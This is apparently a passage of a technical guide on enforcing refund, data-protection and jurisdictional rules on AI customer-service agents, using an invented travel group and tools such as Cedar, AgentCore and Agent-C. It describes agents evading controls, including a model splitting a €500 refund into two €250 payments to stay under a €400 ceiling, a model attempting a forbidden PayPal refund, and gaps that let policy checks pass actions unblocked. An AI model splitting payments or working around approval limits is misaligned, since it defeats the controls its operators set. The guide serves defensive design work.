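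For the invented group, one objective might be "customers receive the refunds they are legally owed, on time". The German mapping for packages would list the events that entitle a customer to a refund, the 14-day deadline, the legal source, the date from which that source applies and the booking fields that prove each condition. The Californian mapping would contain that state's conditions and deadline. The Singaporean mapping would mostly refer to the contract, so its deadline would come from the terms the customer accepted. The payee check would stay outside all three mappings, because the group pays refunds only to the right customer in every jurisdiction.

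This makes gaps easier to find. If the group starts selling in Japan, a lawyer needs to write a Japanese mapping for each objective that lacks one, and the agents can apply the default for unclear cases until the mapping is ready. The group can also test an objective with the same scenario in every country and check whether differences in the results are intentional.

The objective is useful to people but too general to enforce. "Be open about the use of AI" covers both the EU's duty to inform and California's ban on deception, but code that treated the two laws as identical would report a missing notice in California as a breach when it might not be one. ARIA's mappings range from binding EU law to principles from Singapore's financial regulator. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues stress that their mapping is not a legal interpretation. Their two simulations concern unfair lending patterns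 and changes in agents' behaviour, so they provide no evidence about how well jurisdictional mappings work.

### The strictest rule everywhere

The group could avoid most of the mapping work by applying the strictest country's rule everywhere. A large advantage is that the engine would no longer need the customer's country of residence, so a wrong entry for Anna's country would do no harm.

Using the AI notice everywhere is clearly the better choice. It adds only one sentence, none of the three jurisdictions forbids it, and customers lose nothing by reading it. A 14-day refund deadline might also be worth adopting everywhere. The group would lose a little interest on the refunded money, but its staff would have only one deadline to remember.

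Other rules are harder to extend to every customer. European package travellers can cancel without a fee when extraordinary circumstances seriously affect the trip, but the budget brand may not be able to afford to offer customers elsewhere the same right at its current prices. Applying European limits on transfers to every customer would delay bookings for people those limits do not protect.

Sometimes no jurisdiction's rule is the strictest in every respect. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) compares EU, US and Chinese requirements for the identities and credentials that AI systems use. It rates the conflict over audit records as moderate, because requirements to retain logs may clash with the GDPR's principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. Keeping logs for ten years, for example, would preserve more evidence but protect privacy less than deleting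 them after a week. The paper classes some other conflicts as irreconcilable, such as the one between Chinese requirements to file information about algorithms and Western protection of trade secrets.

The group can adopt a strict rule everywhere if complying with it breaks no other law, costs little and takes nothing away from customers. Other rules need to be mapped to the jurisdictions where they apply.

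### A refund that the law requires

Anna's refund shows why even a mapping may not be enough. The group forbids automatic refunds above €400, but German law requires the brand to return her €1,900 by 15 June, 14 days after it cancelled. Neither rule is simply stricter, because the ceiling limits what the agent may pay, while the law sets a minimum that the company must pay.

If bans always take precedence, the engine denies the payment, which is harmless only if someone else then makes it. If the assistant instead tells Anna that her refund "exceeds the permitted amount" and closes the case, the group will probably miss the deadline. If the most specific rule takes precedence, the engine might allow the payment at once, which would be lawful but would bypass the ceiling's protection against fraud and mistakes.

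The group can satisfy both rules because the law allows 14 days. The engine should hold the payment and escalate it to a trained employee, who checks the payee and the amount and releases the money before 15 June.

ARIA makes the same distinction formally. Let D be everything an agent is able to do. A first filter, C, removes whatever law or policy prohibits outright, and leaves the permissible actions D′. A second filter, A, removes whatever the agent currently lacks the authority to do in its role and at the present level of risk. The agent may carry out the remaining actions by itself:

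EDS = A(C(D))

An action inside D′ but outside the effective decision space (EDS) goes to a person, and an action outside D′ is forbidden whatever authority the agent has. Anna's €1,900 refund is inside D′ but outside the EDS, so the engine should escalate it. Paying her €1,900 to the other Anna Weber is outside D′, so the engine should refuse.

If the group wrote both limits as bans in Cedar, both cases would produce Deny. The harness could still distinguish them because Cedar also reports which rules determined a decision. A denial caused only by `refund-cap` would go to the approval queue, and one caused by the payee check would stop the payment. If both bans applied, the payee check would have to take priority.

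The queue has to show the legal deadline, which runs from the end of the contract, not from the customer's request. The new directive explicitly requires payment "without the need for any prior request by the traveller". An agent that acts only when customers write would never start a refund for those who didn't know they could ask. Ordinary code should create the refund case as soon as the brand cancels a tour, remind the reviewer after a week and alert a manager a few days before the deadline. Meanwhile, the assistant can tell Anna that she is entitled to a refund by 15 June and that an employee is checking the details.

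Escalation only works if there are enough reviewers. If a storm forced the invented group to cancel 5,000 German packages in one day, each costing more than €400, reviewing them at four minutes each would take about 333 hours. That would occupy almost five people full-time for two working weeks, at seven hours a day. The group could approve a narrow exception in advance, which is safer than raising the ceiling during the emergency. Under this exception, code could issue the refund without a reviewer if the brand itself cancelled the package, the amount equals the recorded payment and the money returns to the original card.

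### A register of conflicts

Reviewers shouldn't have to work out again for every customer how the ceiling relates to the law. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend keeping a conflict registry, a maintained list of the conflicting requirements, the jurisdictions, the nature of the conflict, how it is currently managed and the remaining risk. They designed it for conflicts between countries' laws, but it also suits a conflict between a law and a company's own rule. The invented group's entry could look like this, with two added fields at the end.

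| Field | Entry for refunds on German packages |
|---|---|
| Conflicting requirements | The group allows no automatic refund above €400; package-travel law requires repayment within 14 days |
| Jurisdictions | Germany, and other EU countries once the group sells there |
| Nature of the conflict | A limit on the agent against a duty of the company |
| Current approach | Hold the payment, show the legal deadline, let trained staff release it |
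| Remaining risk | Staff miss the deadline, especially after mass cancellations |
| Owner | Payments manager, with advice from a German lawyer |
| Next review | After any change in the ceiling or the law, and at least once a year |

Each held payment should carry the number of its entry. The group can then count how often a conflict occurs and check whether reviewers ever reject the payment. If reviewers approve 400 German refunds in a row without finding a mistake, the ceiling may be too low for such refunds, or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully.

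Kurtz and Krawiecka place the completed registry in the second year of their programme, but advise organisations subject to EU, US and Chinese rules to start it during the initial assessment. The travel group should also start early, because it is cheaper to discover the refund conflict before launch than after a customer takes legal action. The registry is a reasonable way to keep records, but Kurtz and Krawiecka acknowledge that nobody has tested the programme over time, so there is no evidence yet that the registry prevents breaches.

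### Who may decide

Kolt and colleagues ask who has the authority to determine the jurisdiction, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities. In practice, these parties and the deployer decide different parts of the question.

Legislators write the rules that determine which country's law applies to a case, and courts apply them in a dispute. A court in Singapore or California would start from its own choice-of-law rules, not from Rome I, so the result can depend on where somebody sues. The refund agent has to act before any court decides, so the deployer has to make a provisional decision, and should do so in advance through the approved table. In the invented group, the legal department would be responsible for the table, and the software firm would put it into code.

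The model's developer has less reason to decide which law applies. It could train a model to follow widely shared legal principles, but it doesn't know where Anna lived when she booked. Customers should be able to correct facts such as an outdated address, with evidence if money depends on the correction. But if they could select the law, some would choose whichever entitled them to the most money, as they might with the brand.

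Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems to determine for themselves which jurisdiction applies to each action. They suggest giving the systems up-to-date legal databases and putting jurisdictional rules in the prompt, and they call for tests of how accurately the systems identify the jurisdiction. This approach may suit an assistant that answers general questions about travel law. For `issue_refund`, a lookup table is better because the group can inspect it and it gives the same answer every time. The model could still flag Anna's mention of a move to Singapore so that an employee can check the record.

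They also propose giving outsiders more insight into legal design decisions, including the choice of jurisdiction. A travel company could do part of this by telling customers which country's refund rules it has applied. Anna could then object before the 14 days ended.

### Contested and changing law

Anna's case is easy to encode because the brand cancelled the tour and its own records prove it. Suppose instead that she had cancelled the trip herself because of wildfires 40 kilometres from the hotel. Under the 2015 directive, she would owe no fee if unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances at the destination or "its immediate vicinity" significantly affected the trip. The directive sets no distance in kilometres for deciding whether the wildfires meet that test.

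Under the recitals of the new directive, an official travel warning can be important evidence, but it is not a condition for free cancellation, so code should not use it as a substitute for the assessment. The warning's relevance depends on the case, including how long before departure the traveller cancelled. The assessment is a prediction from the perspective of an average traveller, based on what was known at the time. Code can collect the warning, the dates and the location of the fire, but a person should decide whether to grant the refund. The agent should not refuse it merely because no warning exists.

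Even experts disagree about such cases. In one German dispute over a cancelled trip, an appeal court ordered the tour operator to repay the price, but in February 2025 a higher court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. A rule the group had copied from the appeal court's judgment would have needed correcting. Kolt and colleagues note that legal systems partly address uncertainty through means such as precedent and accepted methods of interpretation. These help a reviewer reach a defensible decision, but they don't settle an open question firmly enough to justify a hard rule.

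Laws also change after they have been written into code. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in using law as a standard for AI because legislatures and courts keep it up to date, but they add that technical systems have to incorporate the changes. For example, in April 2026 Kurtz and Krawiecka described 2 August as a hard deadline for the EU's high-risk AI rules, but the postponement of those rules took effect only days before that date, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

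Every mapping therefore needs a start date and, where known, an end date. The new package-travel rules will allow an organiser to offer a voucher instead of money. The voucher suspends the right to a refund only if the traveller has received certain information and expressly accepted the voucher on a durable medium, such as an email. The invented group could already write a rule to stop its assistant from treating silence as acceptance, but it should keep the rest of the 2029 mapping inactive until Germany adopts its national law, which may add details the directive leaves open. The engine may need both versions for some time after the change, because a trip booked under the old rules could still be cancelled under them.

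## Checking each action before it runs

Once the invented travel group works out which refund rule applies to a booking, software still has to apply that rule before the refund is sent. The group can write the rule into the agent's prompt, build it into the harness, enforce it at a gateway or rely on operating system limits.

### Four places for a rule

| Place | Information available | What it can stop | Running cost | Who administers it in the invented group |
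|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the model reads | Nothing for certain | More text for the model to process in every round | Assistant's product owner |
| Harness | The conversation, the agent's earlier steps and the arguments of the tool call | Any call that the harness would carry out | Usually under a millisecond per check | Software firm |
| Gateway | The arguments, the customer's verified identity and any facts that the group's code looks up | Any call that passes through it | A small fee and a short delay per call | Security team and payments manager |
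| Operating system | Files, programs and network addresses | Access to anything outside an approved list | Isolated computing capacity | Infrastructure team |

The prompt can't block an action, but it is still worth writing carefully. An agent whose prompt states the budget brand's terms will make fewer calls that another check has to reject, and it is less likely to promise a goodwill refund in its reply. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, published in November 2026, advises companies to enforce controls throughout an agent's workflow rather than rely on the prompt alone.

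A check in the harness has the most context. It could compare the refund with the flight Anna Weber named three messages earlier, information a gateway normally doesn't receive. But the check often runs in the same process as the agent, and in the invented group only the software firm can change it.

A gateway has less context, but several agents can share one, and the people responsible for a rule can edit it themselves. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes it as a main advantage that security and compliance teams can set limits without changing the agent's code. This suits a group whose brands and countries change their rules at different times.

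The operating system can keep an agent from opening files or contacting servers it doesn't need. But it can't distinguish a correct refund from a wrong one, because a €240 payment to either Anna Weber goes to the same payment provider over the same encrypted connection.

Cost is rarely a reason to leave out the gateway. On the busy day described earlier, the invented group's agents made 20,600 lookups and refund requests. At the rates in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, thirty such days would cost about $15 for the policy decisions and $3 for the gateway, not counting emails, logs and the group's own code. Isolated computing capacity costs more, at about $92 a month for one virtual processor in constant use, plus memory.

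### One refund through AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its gateway accepts tool calls in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock* follows a request through the gateway, using an assistant that answers an insurance company's questions about claims. In the invented travel group, Anna Weber's refund of €240 on booking B1 would take the same path:

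1. Anna's login produces a signed token that identifies her as customer 1042. The harness sends the token along with the call to `issue_refund`, and the gateway checks that it is genuine.
2. The gateway runs a request interceptor, a piece of the group's own code. The interceptor looks up B1 and adds the brand, the payee and the amount due to the call, overwriting anything the model wrote in those fields.
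3. The interceptor exchanges Anna's token for a short-lived credential that works only for the brand that sold her trip.
4. The policy engine applies the Cedar rules to the completed call. The payee is customer 1042, the airline owes her €240 and no ban applies, so the engine returns Allow.
5. The gateway forwards the call to the tool, which makes the payment with the narrow credential.
6. A response interceptor removes details that the agent doesn't need, such as the card number, and returns the rest.

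Cedar cannot look anything up, so the interceptor has to run before the policy engine and put the payee and the amount due in the call's arguments. The resource in AgentCore's rules is the gateway itself, not the booking as in the earlier Cedar example, so the group's rules have to read both values from those arguments.

AWS's sample code has a gap between the two steps. The insurance company in the example wants to keep users in the EU from reading individual claims. The interceptor looks up each user's region and enters "UNKNOWN" for anyone missing from its table. The rules ban only the values "EU" and "RESTRICTED", and a broad permission covers everything else, so an EU employee who is missing from the table would be able to read the claims. As with a missing brand, the remedy is to grant the permission only when the region is known.

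The exchange of credentials in step 3 prevents each tool from receiving more access than it needs. If the gateway passed Anna's original token to every tool, a compromised one could use it elsewhere. In AWS's example, the narrow credential also determines which rows the database returns, so an agent that asks for all claims on behalf of one policyholder gets only that person's. For the invented group, the same restriction would be a useful second defence behind `look_up_booking`, since it would still work if somebody made a mistake in the Cedar rules.

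The sample code adds the temporary credentials to the call's arguments before the policy check, and the policy engine logs the full context of every decision. A company that copies the code should check that its logs don't store the credentials.

The response filter in step 6 runs too late to prevent a payment. API7's *Guardrails*, the documentation for another gateway, explains that blocking an output only withholds the result, because the tool has already run. If the filter blocks the confirmation from `issue_refund`, the agent may assume that the refund failed and request it again, so the tool should recognise a repeated request and pay only once.

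Responses also include the list of available tools, which the gateway shortens to match the policy. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, a tool stays on the list if the policy could permit any call to it. `issue_refund` would therefore stay on the refund agent's list even when the policy forbids the refund the agent is handling. Policy covers only tool calls, according to the same documentation. The gateway always allows MCP's other requests, for stored prompts and documents, so the group should offer booking records through a tool, where the policy can control access to them.

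AWS recommends Cedar for any rule that depends only on facts already in the request, and interceptors for anything that needs a lookup or changes the request. Evaluating Cedar rules takes less than a millisecond, and the platform can log each decision automatically. Interceptors take longer to run, and developers have to write their own logging and redeploy the code after every change.

The difference matters most in an emergency. If the invented group's payments manager wants to stop all refunds at 9 p.m., she only needs to add one ban. AWS's walkthrough describes the effect as immediate, while AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* gives a delay of a few seconds.

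According to that page, AWS also lets administrators test a single rule, or the whole policy engine, in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. The engine's setting overrides the settings of individual rules, which could easily mislead a company. If somebody leaves the engine in this mode after a trial, its rules won't block anything, even those marked as active.

These checks evaluate one request at a time, unlike the Dogwood rules. Since June 2026, the gateway can also run classifiers on calls and results, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

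### Microsoft's tools and an agent framework

Microsoft offers several kinds of check, and their names don't reveal which agents they cover. The table is based on its current documentation.

| Check | Agents covered | Steps covered | After a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry guardrails | Agents built in the Foundry Agent Service | User input, tool calls, tool responses and final output | The agent stops until the user writes again |
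| Foundry guardrails for hosted agents | Agents that a developer builds elsewhere and deploys on Foundry, if the developer has configured a guardrail | Prompts and responses | The caller receives an error |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Agents in more than 20 frameworks, through adapters | Tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents | The call fails or waits for approval |
| Middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework | Agents built with that framework | A whole run or a single function call | The developer's code decides, and can end the run |

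The first row has two exceptions. Microsoft excludes agents that a company has only registered in Foundry's control plane, so an agent can appear in the company's overview without any of these checks. The checks on tool calls and responses also work only with the eight kinds of tool Microsoft lists, including Azure Functions and tools described in the OpenAPI format. The settings have no effect on any other tool, so the invented group would have to build `issue_refund` as one of the eight.

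Each step that Foundry scans adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. A refund that needs one lookup and one payment passes through six such steps, so Anna would wait between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds longer. Scanning a step is slower than evaluating a Cedar rule because Foundry runs classification models.

Unlike ordinary Foundry agents, hosted agents don't inherit their model's guardrail. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, a hosted agent runs with no content guardrail if its developer leaves out the guardrail setting. If the software firm changed the invented refund agent from an ordinary Foundry agent to a hosted one, the group could lose its filters without changing any rules.

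Catching a payment to the wrong Anna Weber requires a rule about the payee rather than a content filter. The group could write one for the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that checks an agent's actions against written policies. Microsoft says a company can use the policy engine without the rest of the toolkit or a cloud service.

Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents, lets developers add such checks as middleware. Microsoft's *Termination & Guardrails* distinguishes middleware that wraps an agent's whole run from middleware that wraps each function call. Only the second kind could pause a call to `issue_refund` while code checks that the payee is the customer. Microsoft (2026) recommends combining the framework's content filters with the toolkit's checks on actions, and reports that a check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

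Microsoft calls this combination "complete coverage", which is too strong. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent summary, notes that the toolkit works inside the agent's software, not in the operating system's kernel. The project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers for that reason. The toolkit was still in public preview when the summary appeared.

A newer Microsoft project, the Agent Control Specification, tries to standardise how the parts connect. It defines when checks happen, what information the policy engine receives and which verdicts it can return. Microsoft lists four: allow, warn, deny and escalate. Escalate would suit the invented group's €1,900 package refund, which Cedar can only allow or deny.

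No single component covers every step. agentgateway (2026), a gateway project that works with Microsoft's toolkit, distinguishes eight points where a check can run. The gateway handles the four around model calls and tool calls. The software that hosts the agent must handle the other four, which are start-up, the user's input, the final output and shutdown.

All of these products control only the actions routed through them. Toyoda and colleagues confirmed this limit by comparing the decision records of real controls with what the operating system recorded. The invented group should therefore keep the payment key behind the gateway and have the payment provider reject refund requests from anywhere else.

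### A test with an airline's rules

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a case in which blocking an agent's actions made it more useful.

The experiments used the airline part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's policy as a document and has tools that change bookings. These tools don't enforce the policy. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it. After each conversation, the test compares the final state of the database with the correct one. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures ended with a wrong database and no error message, so neither the agent nor its operator would have had any sign of a problem.

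Reddy and colleagues then added four checks that ran before tool calls. Each was a short piece of code that read the proposed call and the database, then allowed the call or rejected it with a reason. The checks didn't use a model, and they relied only on information the agent could look up itself. They tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the allowance, whether a call changed the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

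Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the checks on. A repetition with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be chance. Blocking helped because a forbidden cancellation permanently leaves the database in the wrong state, while an agent whose action is rejected can still take the correct one.

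In one task, the customer lied to get a booking cancelled. The check used the booking data, not the customer's claims. Agents with checks handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once in 16.

This refutes the claim that enforcement always makes an agent less useful, although "success" here means success by the airline's standards. A customer who wanted the forbidden cancellation would have been happier with the unguarded agent. Reddy and colleagues don't give an overall rate of violations before and after, so readers have to infer the improvement in compliance from the blocked calls and the final databases.

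The individual checks differed greatly in quality. The researchers counted a block as wrong if a correct solution of the task contained the blocked call. They pooled the results from several runs and included a fifth check that they had left out of the final set.

| Check | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Agent has read the record first | 90 | 70 |
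| Baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Rule on basic economy fares (not in the final set) | 18 | 15 |
| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 12-point gain in success to the cancellation check. It was the only one of the five checks whose removal lowered success, but the drop was just 2 points, which seems small if the check explains most of the gain. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. Even the passenger check, which was right every time, didn't help agents finish more tasks. Stopping a forbidden change can still be worthwhile, but an accurate check won't necessarily raise the completion rate.

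In the shop part of the same test, the tools already rejected forbidden changes. The success rate on eight tasks was 62.5% without added checks and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be chance. The researchers trace most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected requests the shop's tools would have accepted. They conclude that where a tool enforces its own rules, a company should skip the extra check or improve the tool. If the invented group's payment provider already refuses to refund more than the original payment, repeating that rule at the gateway adds little benefit and can introduce errors.

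The evidence is also limited to one simulated airline, and the researchers tested the checks on the same policy they used to write them. The rejection messages included reasons, so some of the gain may come from that advice rather than from blocking the action.

### The case for trusting a capable model

Fixed checks do badly with cases that their authors didn't foresee. Suppose Anna Weber's husband booked a trip and is now in hospital. Anna logs in to her own account and asks the group to refund his card. The payee check blocks the refund because he isn't the customer who asked for it, even though he paid for the trip. A capable model that had read the rule's purpose might well see that the refund would harm nobody.

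Some of the results from Reddy and colleagues support this view. The baggage check blocked 40 calls that a correct solution needed, so an agent that understood the allowance would have done better without it. With the stronger model, gpt-5.2, the checks worsened the results on three tasks. The choice of model also mattered more than the checks. Without checks, gpt-5.2 solved 61.2% of the tasks, about 32 points more than gpt-4o-mini, whereas the checks added only 12 points. Hong and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 suggests the same.

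However, the same four checks raised gpt-5.2's success further, from 61.2% to 71.6%. They blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 attempts. On the 18 tasks where this happened, success doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%, so the stronger model struggled most where code could help. This part of the study was not repeated, and the true gain could be close to zero. Newer models probably attempt fewer forbidden changes than gpt-5.2 did.

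The researchers also didn't compare the checks with a prompt that stated the four rules more forcefully. They argue that a better prompt could not have helped with the lying customer, because the model was applying the right rule to false facts. That claim is too strong, since the checks used only data that the agent could also read. An instruction to verify every claim against the booking might have worked some of the time.

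For the invented refund agent, the choice probably depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the payee check wrongly blocks the refund to Anna's husband, an employee spends four minutes on it, but the group may never recover the money if a model wrongly accepts a similar story. It therefore makes sense to keep the check and send unusual cases to a person. A check like the one on baggage should stay off until somebody corrects it, because an employee who has to overrule 40 blocks out of 42 will soon overrule all of them.

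### Explaining a denial

After a denial, the agent still has to respond to the customer, and its next step depends partly on the message it receives. AWS's default message begins "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement" and then gives a reason, for example that no policy applies to the request. This is accurate but doesn't indicate whether the agent should correct the call, ask the customer or give up.

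Agents sometimes handle blocked calls badly. In one of the airline tasks, the small model repeated the blocked call until it ran out of chances, and it failed all five attempts. The models in Cartagena and Teixeira's study kept attempting forbidden calls at about the same rate whether or not software blocked them.

A useful message gives the reason, states whether another attempt could succeed and names the next step. If the invented refund agent chose booking B2 by mistake, the message could read: "This booking belongs to another customer. Ask the customer to confirm the flight and date. If that does not identify their booking, hand the case to staff." The message should leave out the other Anna Weber's details, because the agent might repeat them in its reply. For the €450 luxury refund, the message should state that an employee will decide.

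The group can produce these messages in the harness or in a request interceptor. The harness can translate the name of the rule behind a denial into an instruction for the agent. AWS's *Types of interceptors* explains that a request interceptor can answer the agent without calling the tool. This suits predictable cases, such as a booking with no brand.

A model may ignore even a clear message, so the harness should also count denials. After a second denial on the same request, it could end the run and pass the conversation to a person. Foundry's guardrails are stricter and stop the agent after the first block. That prevents loops and is sensible after an attack, but it would also end the run over an honest mix-up between B1 and B2 that the agent could have corrected with one question.

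A legitimate action that needs a person's approval can stall if nobody answers. AWS advises companies to give each approval request a time limit and to define who receives it next if that limit passes. In the invented group, an unanswered refund request might go from the refund staff to the payments manager after four hours.

### When the check itself fails

A policy engine can crash, lose its connection or receive more requests than it can handle. A system that then lets actions through fails open, and one that stops them fails closed. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open because they didn't want faulty code to block legitimate work. If one of their checks crashed, the harness recorded the error and carried out the call. This is harmless in a simulation, but in the invented group a bug in the payee check could let real money go to strangers, with only a technical error in the logs.

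Payments should therefore fail closed. So should `look_up_booking`, since the check on it keeps customers from reading each other's itineraries. The assistant can still answer general questions about luggage or opening hours, which need no tool, and it can accept refund requests to be processed later. A simple backup check in the harness could compare the customer's number with the one on the booking, which might let customers keep looking up their own trips. But the group would need to update the backup whenever the main rule changes, and that may not be worth the trouble if outages are rare.

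The agent also has to distinguish an outage from a denial. AWS's *Errors* lists separate codes for a denial by the policy engine (403), too many requests (429) and an internal failure (500). People can confuse these too. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno describes connecting a policy engine to an existing gateway, which could then no longer list the tools. He first took the error for an ordinary denial, but the engine had failed to evaluate the policy.

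The invented group could treat the three codes differently. A denial goes back to the agent with an explanation. After a 429, the harness waits a few seconds and tries again without involving the model. After a 500, it tries twice more, then queues the refund and alerts the security team. The assistant tells the customer that the refund is delayed rather than refused.

Retrying a refund can pay the customer twice if the failure occurred after the payment. The connection might break just as the payment provider confirms Anna's €240, and the harness could not determine whether she had been paid. Each refund should carry a unique number that stays the same on every attempt, so that the provider can recognise the repeat and pay only once. When the engine is working again, the harness should send every queued refund through the full check, because an employee may have paid some by hand in the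 meantime. Refunds with the earliest legal deadlines should go first.

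## Checking sequences, data flows and groups of agents

Suppose an airline cancels two flights on one booking with the invented luxury brand, and the brand owes the customer €500. The refund agent requests €500, but the group's €400 ceiling on automatic refunds stops the payment. The agent then requests two refunds of €250. A check applied to each call separately allows both, because the payee is correct and each amount is below the ceiling and no more than the brand still owes. The customer receives €500 without anyone approving it.

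A model given the rule "refunds above €400 need approval" may split a larger refund into smaller ones simply because that finishes the task, even if nobody intends fraud.

### A limit on the total

To catch the second payment, the group needs a rule about the booking's total:

```
hold issue_refund(booking, cents)
if paid[booking] + reserved[booking] + cents > 40000
```

"Hold" means the payment waits for a person. For the first refund, the sum is 25,000 cents, so the payment goes ahead. For the second, it is 50,000 cents, so the engine holds the call. The rule is one line long, but the engine now has to store several things between calls.

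| What the engine must remember | Why |
|---|---|
| Automatic refunds already paid on each booking | The new amount is added to them |
| Refunds allowed but not yet confirmed by the payment provider | A second request may arrive before the first payment finishes |
| The unique number of each refund | A retry after a lost connection should count once |
| Which refunds a person approved | These should not use up the agent's own allowance |

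If two copies of the refund agent make requests at the same moment, both could read a total of zero and both could pay. Reading the total and reserving the new amount therefore have to be a single step that no other request can interrupt. Kaptein and colleagues think slightly outdated records are good enough for most policies, but not always for the most sensitive ones. The product they describe, from Kaptein's company Kyvvu, updates its shared records with a short delay and may miss violations when many agents run at once.

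The group also has to decide whether to total refunds by booking or by customer. A total per booking misses a customer who spreads refunds over three bookings, but a total per customer would hold up ordinary refunds for someone who books for a large family.

### A policy as a function of the path

An execution path is the ordered record of what a system has read, decided and done so far in a task. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes this path into account:

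π<sub>j</sub>(A, P<sub>i</sub>, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The letter j identifies the policy, and the four inputs are as follows:

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- P<sub>i</sub> is the path up to step i. Each step has a type (a model call, a tool call or a delegation), an input and an output.
- s\* is the action the agent proposes. It has a type and an input but no output yet.
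- Σ is the organisation's shared state, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains.

The result is the probability that carrying out s\* would violate policy j. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

An ordinary permission rule is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 otherwise. The refund agent may call `issue_refund`, so this rule returns 0 for every €250 refund, however many came before it. The earlier Cedar rules also check the amount and the payee, but they don't use the path. The rule on the total needs P<sub>i</sub> if both refunds happen in one conversation, and Σ if they happen in two.

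An engine can keep a few running values, such as the total refunded or whether a person has given approval, and update them after each action, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path at every step.

To combine policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that an action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − ∏<sub>j</sub> (1 − π<sub>j</sub>)

Two policies that return 0.1 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The formula treats the policies as independent, and small scores add up quickly. A hundred policies that each return 0.01 give 0.63, which might block an action that no single policy would block on its own. The scores are also not yet real probabilities. Kyvvu's product uses them as severity ratings because nobody has enough labelled records to calibrate them, and the paper reports no experiments. Hard rules avoid this difficulty because they return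 only 0 or 1, so the invented group should probably use only hard rules for money.

### Rules about order

Many path rules concern the order of events. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which has a small language for them. A rule that the refund agent must look up a booking before refunding it would read:

```
Before(issue_refund(booking = b1), True,
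       look_up_booking(booking = b2), b1 == b2)
```

`True` means the rule applies to every refund. The last part requires both calls to concern the same booking. `After` requires a later call, such as a confirmation email, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. Rules can also query the tools' data, for example to compare a refund's destination with the original payment method.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses a solver to check whether the record could still end up satisfying every rule. If not, the model has to produce a different call. With open models, Agent-C can rewind just the faulty part of the text, while closed models have to generate the whole call again. An `After` rule doesn't block the refund, since the email could still follow. If the model tries to finish without sending the email, Agent-C ends the run with an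 error rather than sending it itself.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on 115 retail and 50 airline customer service tasks. The table shows results for two closed models. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model and tasks | Kept to the policy without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
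| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Every run with Agent-C complied with the policy, but the test measured compliance with the same policies that the researchers had encoded and enforced. The completion rates are better evidence, and they rose in all four rows, though the smallest gain could be chance. The researchers also wrote 17 retail scenarios with a malicious customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it. In one scenario from the original retail tasks, a customer insisted on a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card, and the model tried to make the payment although its prompt forbade it.

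Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during a run, so it does not solve the invented group's problem of two refund agents paying at once. For rules that require a customer's consent, the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the approval. The agent calls this tool itself, so a rule that checks for the call can't establish that the customer agreed. The group would do better to have its website record the customer's click.

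### A passport number in a summary

The group forbids passport numbers in emails. Suppose Anna Weber asks the luxury brand's assistant to send proof of her refund to her travel insurer. The refund agent looks up her booking, which includes her passport number, and writes a summary for the assistant. The assistant then drafts the email from the summary. A text filter might recognise the passport number in its usual format, but would probably miss it if the summary wrote the digits as words.

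A data-flow rule ignores the wording and follows where the information came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which uses the logic language Datalog for such rules. The invented group's rule could look like this:

```
HasPassport(e) :- PassportRecord(e).
HasPassport(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasPassport(d).

Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a), OutsideAddress(a), HasPassport(a).
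```

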